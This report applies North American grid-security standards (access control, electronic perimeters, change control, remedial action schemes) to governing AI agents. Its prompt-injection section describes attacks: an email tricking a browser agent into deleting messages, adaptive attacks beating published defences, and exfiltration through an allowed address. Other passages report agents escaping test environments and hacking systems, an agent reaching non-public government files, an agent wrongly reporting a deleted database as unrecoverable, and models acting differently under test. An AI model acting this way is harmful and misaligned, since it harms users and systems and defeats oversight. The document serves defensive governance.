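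In Order No. 919, FERC kept the new phrase and added conditions. NERC must publish clear criteria for using the exception, including the duty to put another protection in place. Companies do not need advance approval, but they must report each exception, the requirement it affects, the reason for it and the alternative protection. NERC must also send FERC an annual report with anonymised totals, starting a year after the standards become binding. Portland General Electric, a utility in Oregon, had suggested much the same compromise.

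FERC wanted the criteria ready for companies that adopt the standards early. The order took effect on May 26, 2026, and companies could adopt the standards starting six months later. ReliabilityFirst's *CMEP September 2026 Update Letter* (2026) lists a NERC webinar on December 7, 2026 that will cover early adoption and how to report exceptions.

### A boundary for an agent

NERC wrote CIP-005 for control systems, but an organisation could build a similar boundary around an AI agent. It would run the agent in an isolated environment, such as a virtual machine with no open route to the internet. It would list the tools the agent may use and the destinations it may reach, and send each action through a gateway that checks it before carrying it out.

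The payments company's list for its server agent might look like this:

| Destination | Permitted action | Recorded reason |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring database | Read server load and error counts | The agent needs them to spot a failing server |
| Payment servers, through the gateway | Restart one server at a time | A quick restart clears the most common fault |
| Configuration store, through the gateway | Change any of twelve named settings, within fixed limits | These settings balance the load between servers |
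| Everything else, including the internet and the backups | None | |

The gateway corresponds to both the intermediate system and the access point, but it also has to check what the agent is asking to do, because a firewall rule might let the agent reach the payment servers without limiting what it does there. If the agent asks to restart twelve servers at once, the gateway refuses because the rule allows only one at a time. It would also catch the engineer's error of 500 instead of 50 if the company had set a limit of 100. The gateway should hold the servers' credentials so that the agent never has them and cannot bypass the gateway.

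The virtualization rules suggest two further precautions. The agent should have no route to the settings of its own environment or gateway, which are its equivalent of a management interface. The gateway should also run on separate hardware. This agent restarts servers, and if the gateway ran on one of them, a routine restart could shut down the agent's own controls.

Some of the company's tools will not fit the scheme. An old accounting program might offer only full access or none, so a team that wants an agent to read one report would have to let it change every record. Under an approach like FERC's, the team could go ahead without waiting for approval, but it would have to add another protection, such as a read-only copy of the data, and report the exception to someone outside the team. If 60 of the company's 200 agents had such exceptions, its managers would know that the boundary was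 weaker than it looked.

Monitoring inside the boundary is less easily applied to AI agents. The company can log every action and store the log where the agent cannot alter it. This separate record is useful because an agent's own account can be wrong, as when Replit's agent reported that a deleted database could not be recovered. A baseline for normal behavior is harder to set, because an agent that behaves unusually may only have found another way to do its work. The company could still set alarms for a few clear signs, such as repeated attempts to reach a blocked destination.

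### When isolation fails

Isolated environments can fail, even at the companies that know the models best. OpenAI and Anthropic have both disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on December 4, 2026, that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of the two companies as soon as that month. The Commission had asked both companies by mid-October how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (2026).

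Since August 2, 2026, the EU's AI Act has allowed the Commission to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine a provider up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption puts this kind of testing outside the Act. A rule modelled on CIP-002 would avoid that dispute because it would rate a test environment by the systems an agent could affect from there, whatever the company called it.

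### Instructions hidden in permitted content

A boundary can also work as designed and still let an attack through. In a prompt injection, an attacker puts instructions into material that an agent will read, such as an email or a web page, and the agent follows them as if its user had given them. Like the SolarWinds updates, the material arrives through a permitted route but has harmful content. A company can test updates before installing them and accept them from only a few suppliers, but a customer-service agent has to read messages from anyone.

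Anthropic measured the risk in *Piloting Claude for Chrome* (2025), which announced a version of Claude that operates a web browser. It ran 123 test cases based on 29 attack scenarios. The attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without added defences and 11.2% with them. In one case, an email claimed that the user's messages had to be deleted for security reasons, and the agent deleted them without asking. In November 2025 Anthropic reported a rate of about 1% for a newer model on a different test, and said this was still a meaningful risk.

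Even a 1% success rate is high if an attacker can keep trying. If each malicious email independently had a 1% chance of working, an attacker who sent 300 would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Attackers can also learn from their failures. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Milad Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each of twelve published defences against prompt injection and similar tricks. They beat most of the defences more than 90% of the time, although most of the papers introducing them had reported near-zero attack success rates.

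An organisation should therefore assume that some injected instructions will work, and use the boundary to limit what they can achieve. If a hidden instruction tells the server agent to send customer records to an unknown website, the attempt fails because the website is not on the list of allowed destinations. But an attacker may be able to misuse a destination that is on the list, as *Claude Pirate* (2025), by the security researcher Johann Rehberger, showed. The environment in which Claude ran code could by default reach only a few addresses, one of which belonged to Anthropic's own service. Hidden instructions could make Claude upload a user's files to that address, into an account that the attacker controlled. To stop this, a gateway would have to check the receiving account as well as the address.

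### The cost of each opening

An agent with no openings would be safest, but it could do no work. The payments company's refund agents have to read customers' messages and send money, and an attacker wants an agent that can do both. The company could split the job. One agent, with no power to act, would read the messages and pass on only an order number and an amount. An ordinary program would then check that the order existed, that it had not already been refunded and that the amount did not exceed the price. An attacker who hid an instruction in a message could still get a false refund on a real order, but could not empty an account or copy the customer list. Customers with unusual problems, however, would have to wait for a person.

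A control network has a fairly stable set of connections, so its owner can list them all and explain each one. The company can do the same for some agents, such as the server agent with its three permitted destinations. But a list of approved sites would defeat the purpose of a research assistant that may need any page on the web. The company can leave such an agent's reading unrestricted only if it keeps the agent away from any tool that can change a live system and from confidential data, since even a request for a web page can carry data out in its address.

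## Deciding who may operate critical systems

The payments company's gateway can block a request to restart twelve servers at once, but it will carry out a permitted change for any person or program with a valid login. The company still has to decide who should have a login. Power companies make that decision under two standards. CIP-004 covers access to critical computers, and PER-003 covers the people who run the grid from a control room.

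### How a person gains and loses access

CIP-004-7, in force since January 2024, applies mainly to high impact systems and to medium impact systems that outsiders can reach over a network. It also covers the login and door-access systems that protect them. A company whose systems are all low impact is exempt.

Suppose a power company hires an engineer to maintain servers in a control centre. Before granting access, the company must confirm the engineer's identity and check criminal records for the past seven years, covering where the engineer lives now and anywhere they lived for at least six months in a row. If it cannot obtain the full seven years, it checks what it can and records the reason. It must also train the engineer in nine subjects, such as recognising a cyber incident and recovering a failed system, and authorise access based on need. Contractors go through the same checks. NERC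 lets each company decide what counts as need and which criminal records should rule someone out.

The standard sets these intervals and deadlines:

| Step | When |
|---|---|
| Remind staff of good security practice | Every calendar quarter |
| Train each person | Before access, then at least every 15 calendar months |
| Check identity and criminal record | Before access, then at least every seven years |
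| Confirm that everyone with access has an authorisation record | Every calendar quarter |
| Confirm that each account's privileges are correct and necessary | At least every 15 calendar months |
| Cut off a departing person's badge and remote access | Within 24 hours |
| Remove access that a transferred person no longer needs | By the end of the day after the company decides this |
| Revoke a departed person's own accounts and change shared passwords that person knew (high impact systems only) | Within 30 calendar days |

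In the quarterly check, the company compares its list of approved people with the list of people who have access, which exposes any account that nobody approved. The 15-month check looks at what each account can do. If an engineer moves to the planning department but keeps the old privileges, the quarterly check may find nothing wrong because the engineer is still on both lists, but the 15-month check should find the extra privileges.

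### Who may act without asking

NERC's *PER-003-2* requires regional coordinators, transmission operators and the organisations that balance supply and demand to staff their real-time operating positions with certified system operators. Operators must pass an exam to earn the certificate and complete continuing education to keep it. The regional coordinator's certificate covers eight areas, including voltage, protection systems and emergency operations. According to *Everything You Need to Know About the NERC Certification Exam*, a guide from the training company HSI, anyone may take the exam, but most utilities also require some education and experience.

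An uncertified person may do this work only under the direct supervision of a certified operator at the same desk, who remains ultimately responsible for it. NERC rates any failure to staff a desk with a certified operator as severe.

Certification matters because operators may have no time to ask for permission. A related training standard that NERC submitted to FERC for approval extended training to local control-centre staff who "can act independently to operate or direct the operation" of transmission equipment in real time. Hesitation can be as harmful as a wrong action. In a filing on operator training, FERC quotes the 2003 blackout investigators on the failure to declare an emergency while operators could still have intervened.

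The grid's rules therefore separate access from the competence to act alone. An agent with a login can act immediately, even if no one has tested its competence. If the payments company wants its server agent to do some things alone and ask before doing others, it has to build that distinction into the gateway.

### Giving an agent its own identity

CIP-004's checks begin by confirming a person's identity. Many organisations skip this step for AI agents by letting an agent log in as its user. If the agent then deletes a file, the log shows that the user deleted it. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post by Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US agency that publishes technical guidance, recommends giving each agent its own identifier and credentials, tied to the person or system that operates it. The credentials should be short-lived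 and narrow in scope. Anyone who copies a permanent key can use it, and such keys are often left unprotected in configuration files and logs.

NIST is still working out how to apply this advice. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, asked the public how to limit an agent to the access it needs when nobody can fully predict its actions. They also asked how an agent could prove its authority for a particular action, and whether its identity should be permanent or last for a single task. The planned project covers agents inside organisations and leaves out unknown agents that arrive from elsewhere. NIST received more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. By mid-November the project's page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*,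 offered a summary of the comments but no finished guide. ("SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", the US administration's term for AI.)

### Tracing authority back to a person

An identifier shows which agent is acting, but the company also needs to know who gave it the authority. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, propose a way to prove this by extending OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, the protocols that let a calendar app read a user's travel bookings without the user's password. It works like this:

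1. The user logs in to an identity provider, which issues a signed token that identifies the user.
2. The user registers the agent, which gets its own token. This can also describe what the agent can and cannot do.
3. The user signs a delegation token that refers to the other two and sets out the agent's permissions. It should also contain an expiry time or an address where others can check whether the user has revoked it.
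4. Any service that the agent contacts checks the tokens before granting access.

For example, if a user types a card number and a budget into an agent's instructions for booking a flight, the agent might ignore the budget or leak the number. With a delegation token, the booking site stores the card and enforces the spending limit itself.

South and colleagues recommend basing permissions on resources, such as a folder or a database, because ordinary software can enforce those limits reliably. Tasks are harder to define, since "draft a financial report" could involve almost any file. South and colleagues suggest that a user describe the limits in plain language, let a language model turn them into formal rules, and then review the rules. They do not say how often the model would mistranslate the limits, which makes the user's review important.

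Agents can also pass work to other agents, and the link to the person who first assigned it may get lost. Dalugoda (2026), in *HDP*, proposes a record that travels with the task and gains a signed entry at each handover. Each signature covers all the earlier entries, so nobody without the signing key can change an entry without being detected. The record does not stop an agent from exceeding its authority, and an agent fooled by a hidden instruction could add a validly signed entry that misdescribes what it is doing.

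### Issuing, reviewing and revoking the server agent's permission

The payments company could adapt CIP-004's steps for its server agent. It would issue the permission as follows:

1. The company registers the agent under its own identifier, records its model version and instructions, and names the head of payment operations as its owner.
2. Engineers test the agent on a copy of the payment servers. The test takes the place of training and a background check.
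3. The owner signs a grant for the actions on the gateway's list. The head of security also signs, because the agent has a high impact rating.
4. The gateway issues the agent a credential that lasts 15 minutes, and checks that the grant is still valid before renewing it.

The grant expires after 90 days and does not let the agent delegate to others. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) lists all three restrictions (a time limit, a limit on further delegation and a requirement for several approvers) among its delegation types for agents. The grant should also be narrower than the owner's authority. If the owner may change 40 settings, the agent does not need all of them.

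Reviews could be much more frequent than on the grid. Software could compare the active agent accounts with the signed grants every night, which would replace CIP-004's quarterly check at almost no cost. Every 90 days, the owner would check the gateway's log and decide whether the agent still needs each privilege. If the agent has used only nine of the twelve settings it may change, the owner can withdraw access to the other three after checking that none is needed in a rare emergency. A new model version should be treated as a new agent and go through the tests before it touches a live server, even if the last review was recent.

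CIP-004's 24-hour deadline for revoking access would be far too slow for an AI agent. A refund agent that issues $500 every ten seconds could pay out $4.32 million in a day. Help Net Security's *How to use NIST and ISO frameworks to govern AI agents* recommends permissions that an organisation can revoke in real time. The payments company can do this at the gateway, which would refuse the agent's next request. It should also cancel any jobs the agent has scheduled and restore the last good configuration if the agent was halfway through a change. Finally, it should replace any password or key the agent could have read, much as a power company changes the shared passwords that a departing employee knew.

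Revocation is harder when an agent's credentials work in other organisations' systems. A service can check Dalugoda's record offline, without a central register, but the check would not show that the user had withdrawn the authority. The record remains valid for 24 hours by default, though Dalugoda suggests a lifetime of minutes where security matters more. In *Provable Authority*, Blackburn, Hines and colleagues (2026) describe a stricter design from their company, ChainIT. The system checks the agent's current authority before each payment and issues a credential that works only once, for that exact payment. Before issuing the credential, it also reserves the amount against any shared limit, so two refund agents cannot both spend the last $500. However, payments may have to wait if the checking service fails.

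The owner may also leave. If the agent's authority comes only from the head of payment operations, it should end when that person's authority ends, but then there may be nobody to restart failed servers that night. The survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes a scheme called VERA that keeps a shared agent's access active as long as at least one independent line of authorisation remains valid. The payments company could get the same result by having a deputy sign a separate grant in advance. The deputy would then be responsible for the agent, and should know that before signing.

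### The case against treating an agent as a vetted person

Some people in the power industry oppose giving agents any such permissions on the grid. In *Why not let AI operate the power grid?*, a February 25, 2026 essay on Energy Central, the blogger Tom Alrich responds to grid-security specialists who had discussed expanding the CIP standards to allow AI in systems that monitor or control the grid.

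Alrich argues that people accept a risky technology only if they can assess the risk before they use it, and if the supplier will fix any serious fault or at least warn them that it cannot. Alrich thinks large language models, the kind of AI behind most current agents, meet neither condition. Engineers could read the if-then rules of older expert systems, but nobody can predict what a language model will do by reading the relationships it has learned. For the same reason, a supplier cannot be sure of removing a fault. It can add a control that blocks the known form, but the fault may return in a slightly different one.

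If an agent could cut power to a line in an emergency, nobody could be certain that it would never invent one. Alrich holds that the grid needs certainty, and therefore wants NERC never to rewrite CIP-004 to give agents access as though they were people who had passed a background check and completed training. Alrich would still allow an agent to advise an authorised person, who then decides.

Alrich's point about fixes is strong. Nasr and colleagues found this pattern in most of the prompt-injection defences they attacked.

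The demand for certainty is harder to defend. No human operator can offer it, and grid planners follow the N-1 criterion because they expect that any single element may fail. The grid also relies on automatic devices that, once reviewed by engineers, disconnect plants without human approval. Alrich could fairly reply that engineers can read those devices' logic. Alrich's examples of harm are also weak evidence about permissions. Alrich got most of them by asking Google's AI, and they include abusive chatbots and a fatal self-driving car crash. Only one, a $250,000 transfer to a fraudulent account, clearly involves an agent misusing its access to a company's systems.

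Limiting an agent to advice may also protect less than Alrich expects. If a tool has been right 500 times, an operator with two minutes to decide may approve its next suggestion without really checking it. Fisher and Galluzzo also warn about this habit. Alrich acknowledges that an operator might trust AI blindly, but sees this as a sign of a much bigger problem in the industry. Better operators would help, but anyone given a long series of suggestions that are nearly always right is likely to develop the habit. An advisory role also doesn't settle every question about access, as FERC's auditors found when they looked at AI tools in 2026.

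### What a background check can show

CIP-004 requires background checks but does not require anyone to audit a person's mind. A background check cannot predict a first offence, reveals little about how someone will behave under pressure, and can be almost seven years old. NERC does not ask companies to show that the people who pass it behave any better than the people who fail. Excluding AI agents because their behaviour cannot be predicted perfectly would mean excluding engineers on the same grounds.

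But companies have other reasons to trust engineers. An engineer who sabotages a control centre can lose their career or go to prison, and software faces no such penalty. Engineers are also less likely than copies of one model to fail all at once. And an engineer who finds an instruction from a stranger in a log file will probably report it, whereas an agent may carry it out. The weakness of background checks is a good reason not to demand certainty about agents, but agents may still need a stronger check than engineers do.

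### Testing agents by performance

The operator's exam is a better model for agents than the background check, because it tests what a candidate can do. The Box Commons' *Comment on NCCoE AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, sent to NIST by a trade association that is still forming, similarly proposes that an agent need a certificate of safe behaviour before anyone authorises it to act in sensitive settings.

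Engineers can test an agent far more thoroughly than an examiner can test a person. Suppose the payments company runs its server agent through *n* simulated faults and sees no dangerous action. If the trials are independent and typical of live work, the company can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about 3/*n*. After 1,000 clean trials, that limit is 0.3%. At that rate, an agent that handles 50 faults a day could still take about 55 dangerous actions a year. After 30,000 clean trials, the figure falls to about two a year, and the gateway limits the damage each could do.

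These numbers apply to live work only to the extent that the tests resemble it. Attackers look for cases the tests left out, and a model that can tell a test from live work may behave differently in each. Examiners assume that a person who understands voltage control can handle a fault that was not on the exam. This assumption is riskier for an agent, which may solve a hard problem and then fail on an easy variation of it. A new model version would also need its own trials, since the 30,000 clean results came from the old one.

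PER-003's rule for uncertified staff suggests a middle option between an agent that only gives advice and one that acts alone. The server agent could work under the direct supervision of an engineer who keeps ultimate responsibility. It might restart servers by itself, since a needless restart does little harm, but wait for the engineer to approve each configuration change. Once it had a long enough record with a particular setting, the company could let it change that setting alone. This works only if the engineer has time to check each change. A certified operator can watch one trainee in the next chair, but an engineer can't properly review changes from 40 agents that each wait only seconds for an answer.

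## AI tools already inside utilities

Alrich objects to agents that would operate the grid. Power companies have adopted more ordinary AI tools, and some now run on networks that the CIP standards protect. NERC wrote the standards with people and conventional software in mind, so auditors have to apply them to AI as written.

### What auditors saw in 2026

The third lesson in FERC's October 2026 audit report concerns AI. FERC staff based the report on audits of several US companies in the year to September 30, 2026, with help from NERC and the Regional Entities. According to Ampyx Cyber, the staff found AI tools increasingly embedded in networks subject to the CIP standards. Companies generally had the tools under control but differed in how they handled the tools' access. The audits are confidential and covered only a few companies, so they are weak evidence of how common such tools are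 across the industry.

FERC staff gave ChatGPT, Google Gemini and Microsoft 365 Copilot as examples and called them "super intelligence" tools, using the administration's term for all AI. An executive order of September 29, 2026 told federal agencies to adopt the term, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained that November. All three products are general-purpose assistants, which people mostly use to write, search and summarize.

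The lesson relies on three requirements of CIP-004-7. R4 covers who may have access to critical systems and how often the company checks that access, and R5 covers how quickly the company must revoke it. R6 sets similar rules for BES Cyber System Information, which is information that could help an attacker, such as a diagram of a control centre's network. An AI assistant raises questions under all three because it can retrieve things that its users could not otherwise reach, or did not know they could reach.

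Suppose a scheduler asks an assistant when a substation is due for maintenance, and the answer includes a diagram of the substation's control network. If the assistant searched with the scheduler's account, the scheduler could already have opened the diagram, perhaps because someone saved it in the wrong folder years ago, and the company would need to fix the folder. If the assistant searched with a service account, which belongs to the software, it may have given the scheduler a file that nobody had authorised the scheduler to see, and the company would need to fix the assistant's account. Removing access can also be difficult, because a connection that a departing engineer set up between the assistant and a document store may still work after the company closes the engineer's account.

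R6 defines access as an individual's ability to both obtain and use the information. FERC staff did not have to decide whether an assistant counts as an individual, because the lesson is about access that the tools "facilitate" for people. That approach works while a person is reading the answers, but it would fit less well if an agent read the diagram and acted on it without showing it to anyone.

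### What is binding and what is voluntary

Ampyx Cyber reports that FERC staff also listed points to consider under four other standards: CIP-005, CIP-007, CIP-011 and CIP-013. A single request could involve all four. A technician might paste a control-centre server's log into a cloud-based assistant and ask for a summary. The log may contain addresses and account names that CIP-011 requires the company to protect. If the technician works from inside the perimeter, the text leaves through a connection that the company must justify under CIP-005. The software on the technician's machine may need patches and monitoring under CIP-007, and buying it may require a review of the supplier under CIP-013.

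Of these, monitoring may need the most new work. Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Management for Utilities* suggests that companies check whether they log prompts, tool calls, privilege changes and outgoing messages well enough to reconstruct an incident. An ordinary login record would show that the technician used the assistant at 2:15, but not what they gave it.

R4 to R6 were already binding before the audit report, so a company that lets an assistant pass protected information to an unauthorised employee could already face a penalty. The report created no new standard, but staff also recommended some practices that the standards do not require, and companies may decline to follow those. Even the staff's view of the binding rules has limited legal force. FERC's *2024 Lessons Learned from Commission-Led CIP Reliability Audits* (2024) and the 2025 edition both carry a notice that they do not bind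 the Commission. Companies still have good reason to read these reports, which show what auditors are likely to look for next.

In the 2025 audits, a company that used a cloud service to control its door locks had no written agreement with the supplier on who was responsible for security. It could not demonstrate compliance with CIP-004-7 or CIP-010-4, according to a post on Energy Central. A company that rents an AI tool without such an agreement could have the same problem, even if the AI never makes a mistake.

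### An update that nobody requested

CIP-010 is the grid's main rule on change control. For each high or medium impact system, the company records a baseline of the operating system or firmware, the commercial and open-source software it has installed, any custom software, the open network ports and the security patches.

Before anyone changes an item in the baseline, the company must approve the change and identify which security controls it could affect. For high impact systems, it must also test the change first. After any change, it must verify that those controls still work. At least every 35 days, it must compare high impact systems with their baselines to find unapproved changes.

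These steps work well for software that the company installs. But many AI products use a model that runs on the supplier's computers, and the supplier can replace that model without changing the customer's baseline. Ampyx Cyber identified this gap in September 2026, shortly before FERC staff published their report.

Suppose a high impact control centre uses a program, version 4.2, to sort alarms. During a storm, hundreds may arrive within minutes. The program sends them over an approved connection to the supplier's model, which returns them in order of urgency. One Tuesday night, the supplier switches to a newer model. The utility's controls would respond like this:

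| Control | What happens |
|---|---|
| Approval of changes | Nobody files a request, because the utility has nothing to install |
| Testing before a change | No test takes place, because the baseline is not changing |
| Check that new software is genuine | There is no new file to check |
| Comparison every 35 days | The program is still version 4.2, with the same ports and patches |
| Electronic security perimeter | The traffic goes to the same permitted address |
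| Quarterly access check | The same people have access |

On Wednesday, the operators see their alarms in a different order. If the new model ranks a broken cooling fan above an overloaded line, they may lose the minutes they need to reduce the load on that line. Unlike FirstEnergy's alarms, which failed in 2003, these would still appear, but in a misleading order, and an auditor checking the utility's records would see no change.

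The new model may well be better than the old one, but the utility would have no evidence either way and may not know to look for any. The payments company would have the same problem. It planned to treat each new model version as a new agent, which it can do only if it learns that the version has changed.

The gap is smaller when a utility runs the model on its own machines, because the utility then installs each new model as software. Some utilities already prefer to keep AI in-house. *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector* (Stewart, Yockey and colleagues, 2025), a white paper from Idaho National Laboratory, describes VoltWrite, a private system that Dairyland Power Cooperative built and now offers to other rural cooperatives. An in-house model can still behave differently if someone rewrites its instructions or changes the documents it searches, and CIP-010's five baseline items may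 not capture either change.

### How a utility could notice

The utility could test the model's answers as well as check the product's version. It might keep 400 sets of past alarms, have engineers agree on the most urgent alarm in each, and run the sets through the service every night. If the old model ranked the right alarm first in 380 sets and the new one does so in 352, the success rate has fallen from 95% to 88%. That drop is too large to blame on chance, so the utility could go back to sorting alarms by fixed rules while it investigates. With only 20 sets, a fall from 19 to 18 could easily be chance.

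A steady score is only partly reassuring, because the new model might also get 380 right but fail on a different 20 sets, including the overloaded line. Engineers should therefore read the cases where the two models disagree, even when the totals match.

A nightly test finds a change only after it has happened. To learn of it beforehand, the utility needs a contract that requires the supplier to give notice and, preferably, to keep the old model available for a while. Large utilities may be able to get such terms. Stewart and colleagues point out that smaller ones often lack the bargaining power to make suppliers adjust their products, and are more likely to buy AI tools than to build them. A general duty on suppliers to announce model changes would help these utilities more than a rule requiring each one to negotiate. NERC could not easily impose that duty, because most software suppliers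 are not on its register.

### Changes that should reopen an approval

According to Ampyx Cyber, seven kinds of change, including model updates, should make a utility reconsider an AI tool it has approved. The last column of the table below compares each kind of change with the five items in a CIP-010 baseline.

| Change | Why it matters | Evidence to keep | Would the baseline show it? |
|---|---|---|---|
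| Identity or service account | Different people or software can act, perhaps without a clear trace | Owner, approval, reviews and revocations | No |
| Permissions | A tool that could only read may now write or execute | Permissions before and after, and access tests | No |
| Connected systems and data | The tool reaches further | Connection diagrams and lists of allowed destinations | Only if a port or installed software changes |
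| Model version | The tool behaves differently under the same product name | Model identifier, date, test results and decision on whether to go back | Not if the supplier runs the model |
| Human approval points | Advice may turn into action | Workflow settings and sign-offs | No |
| Features managed by the vendor | The tool gains abilities that nobody requested | Contract terms, list of features and a way to switch them off | Only if installed software changes |
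| Software package or update | New code enters an approved environment | Proof of source, integrity check, and test and installation records | Yes |

Other checks would eventually reveal some of the changes that the baseline misses. For example, CIP-004's privilege review should identify a service account that has gained too much access, but the company may do that review only every 15 months.

Companies usually assess a change by asking whether it could disrupt operations. Ampyx Cyber argues that when the change is to an AI tool, they should also ask whether it expands what the tool can monitor, recommend or do. For example, a vendor might add a button that lets the alarm program silence alarms as well as sort them. The update could disrupt nothing, yet the program would have gone from advising operators to acting for them.

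Reopening every approval in full would take a lot of work. A utility with 30 AI tools, each with a new model every month, would face 360 reviews a year, and staff would probably start to approve them without much thought. The utility could use impact ratings to limit the work. An automatic test may be enough for a tool that drafts letters, but a person should approve any new model for a tool that can act on a critical system. New permissions are rarer and easier to understand than new models, so the utility could review all of them.

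### New York asks for an inventory

A utility needs to know which AI tools it has before it can review them. On September 17, 2026, the New York State Public Service Commission ordered 12 electric, gas and water companies, including Con Edison, National Grid and Central Hudson, to report every use of AI in their operations. The order covers some systems that the CIP standards do not, because section 215 excludes local distribution and does not apply to gas or water.

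Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* reports that the Commission was concerned that utilities were coming to depend on systems prone to false output, bias, configuration errors, cyberattacks and "functional brittleness". Con Edison said it used AI for customer service and inspections, and to find failing equipment early. The New York Power Authority had used it to analyse drone data for managing vegetation near its lines. The Commission's chair, Rory Christian, said that some of this work had already benefited New Yorkers but that new tools also brought risks.

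Ampyx Cyber's *New York Utility AI Inventory Order* describes two reports that utilities had to file by November 16, 60 days after the order. One had to describe each AI system, its purpose and its level of human oversight. The other had to disclose the company's rules for AI, including how it tests systems before use, how people can override them and how it protects private data. The Commission plans to judge these rules against commonly accepted AI governance frameworks. Utilities must also state whether a system uses classical machine learning or generative AI, according to The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026).

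The order defines AI as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people set, which matches the definition in federal law. This is broad enough to include a program that has forecast electricity demand for years. It leaves utilities less room to repeat what many did in 2008, when they used their own methods to identify critical assets and reported none. But the inventory may list a demand-forecasting program next to an agent that can switch equipment, and the three items required for each system do not include its permissions. A utility could accurately report that a person approves every action without mentioning that the tool's credentials would let it act without approval.

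An inventory also goes out of date. Dennis DiBari, who presented the order for the Department of Public Service, called it "step zero" and planned to propose that utilities update it as new uses appeared. Christian said utilities would report twice a year, and some news coverage described this as a requirement, but the order requires only the two November filings. No results appear to have emerged by early December, less than three weeks after the deadline.

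Even twice-yearly reports could miss a lot. On June 18, 2026, an OpenAI agent doing research during an internal test got into non-public files on an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics. OpenAI ran both the model and the test but did not learn of this until August 11, about eight weeks later. Ampyx Cyber argues that a utility will usually know less than the developer about an agent that a vendor controls. The utility might describe such an agent correctly in November and not know what it is doing a month later.

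Arizona has moved more slowly. In March 2026, Lea Márquez Peterson, one of its utility commissioners, opened an inquiry to gather information on how utilities use AI in areas such as forecasting, storm response and plant operations. The commission scheduled a workshop for October 21.

### Guidance for control systems

None of these inquiries settles how much control a utility should give to AI. NERC published a white paper on AI in real-time grid operations in November 2024, but it imposes no duties. In December 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA, its Australian counterpart and several partner agencies issued voluntary guidance titled *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means the computers that run physical equipment. The agencies advise operators to learn how AI can fail, adopt it only where it has a clear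 use, test and govern it, and ensure that people can oversee it. They also advise against using large language models to make safety decisions.

Stewart and colleagues, writing for the Department of Energy, say that the electric sector has no widespread regulation of AI and that rules will not keep pace with its adoption. That is compatible with FERC's third lesson. The CIP standards control some of what an AI tool can reach, but they do not test whether its advice is good.

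Stewart and colleagues recommend matching the controls on an AI tool to the consequences of an error. A utility can automate energy reports for customers fairly freely. For an action such as disconnecting faulty equipment, it may need to combine AI with conventional controls and a way for people to take over. For any AI that will act on the grid, they also recommend testing in a detailed simulation and then in gradual field trials.

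Utilities can check an AI's proposals against the laws of physics, which many other users of AI can't do. The US grid runs at 60 hertz, and a drop of 0.2 hertz is a major event, although a model trained on general data might treat it as noise. Raising the voltage in one place also affects neighbouring parts of the network. A conventional program can calculate these effects and reject a proposal that would break a physical limit. Stewart and colleagues note, however, that if the check comes only after the model has answered, a rejection means starting again. In an emergency, there may not be time for a second attempt.

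The utility would then need its manual fallback, which works only if the operators still know how to run the system without the AI. Stewart and colleagues warn that people may get used to not understanding the grid as it grows too complex for them to follow. A utility could guard against this by switching the tool off during regular drills and timing how long its operators take to do the work themselves.

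## Approving machines that act on the grid by themselves

Operators who stay in practice can take over when an AI tool fails if they have enough time, but some grid faults leave only seconds, too little for even a certified operator to read the alarm and respond. Power companies therefore let certain automatic systems disconnect plants, lines and customers without human intervention. NERC has a standard for approving these systems before they enter service.

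### What a remedial action scheme does

A remedial action scheme detects a condition that engineers defined in advance and responds with a set action, such as disconnecting a generator or cutting off some customers. Suppose a 900 MW power plant supplies a city over two lines, each able to carry 600 MW. Normally each line carries 450 MW. If one trips, the other must carry all 900 MW, so it overloads and may trip too. A scheme that monitors both lines can disconnect a 300 MW generating unit at the plant as soon as one line is lost, leaving 600 MW on the other.

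Without the scheme, the N-1 criterion would normally limit the plant to 600 MW at all times, in case a line failed. The scheme lets the owner sell another 300 MW, but everyone else on the grid shares the risk that the scheme will malfunction. That is a good reason for someone other than the owner to approve it.

Henneberg and Erwin's *NERC Standard PRC-012-2 Remedial Action Schemes* used figures from 2013 and 2016 to count about 552 schemes in North America, just over half of them in the West.

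### From application to approval

The standard, PRC-012-2, has been in force since January 2021. Earlier drafts left each region to write its own review procedure. FERC declined to approve these "fill-in-the-blank" standards in 2007, according to *Remedial Action Schemes Reliability Standard* (2017), its order approving PRC-012-2.

NERC's *Remedial Action Schemes* (2023) requires that before a new scheme enters service, its owner describe the conditions that trigger it, the actions it takes, and its settings and equipment. The owner must also submit studies showing that the scheme solves its intended problem and does not interfere with other automatic systems. The studies must also show what happens if a part fails.

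The application goes to the reliability coordinator, which oversees the grid across a whole region. NERC chose the coordinator because it has the widest view of the grid and is unlikely to have a business interest in the scheme. The coordinator works through a checklist but may ask about anything that affects reliability. The owner must resolve every problem the coordinator finds before switching the scheme on, and the coordinator has the final say.

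The coordinator has four months for the review unless the two sides agree on another schedule. The Bonneville Power Administration told FERC that western reviews took two weeks and asked for a four-week limit. FERC kept the four months so that the whole continent would have the same default.

An owner also needs approval to retire a scheme or change how it works. New triggers, actions or logic require a review, but a small adjustment may not. For example, an owner can lower the power flow at which a scheme becomes active from 500 to 450 MW without a new review, if nothing else changes.

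### Failing to act and acting by mistake

PRC-012-2 requires the owner to plan for a scheme failing to act when the grid needs it and for it acting when nothing is wrong. If one component fails during an emergency, the grid must still meet the performance requirements that the scheme was meant to satisfy. If one component malfunctions and triggers the scheme, the grid must remain stable without cascading outages, and equipment and voltages must stay within their limits.

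Protection against one error can increase the other. Suppose a controller misses 1% of real emergencies and acts wrongly in 1% of harmless disturbances. If controllers make their errors independently, the results are:

| Design | Emergencies missed | Harmless disturbances that trigger it |
|---|---|---|
| One controller | 1% | 1% |
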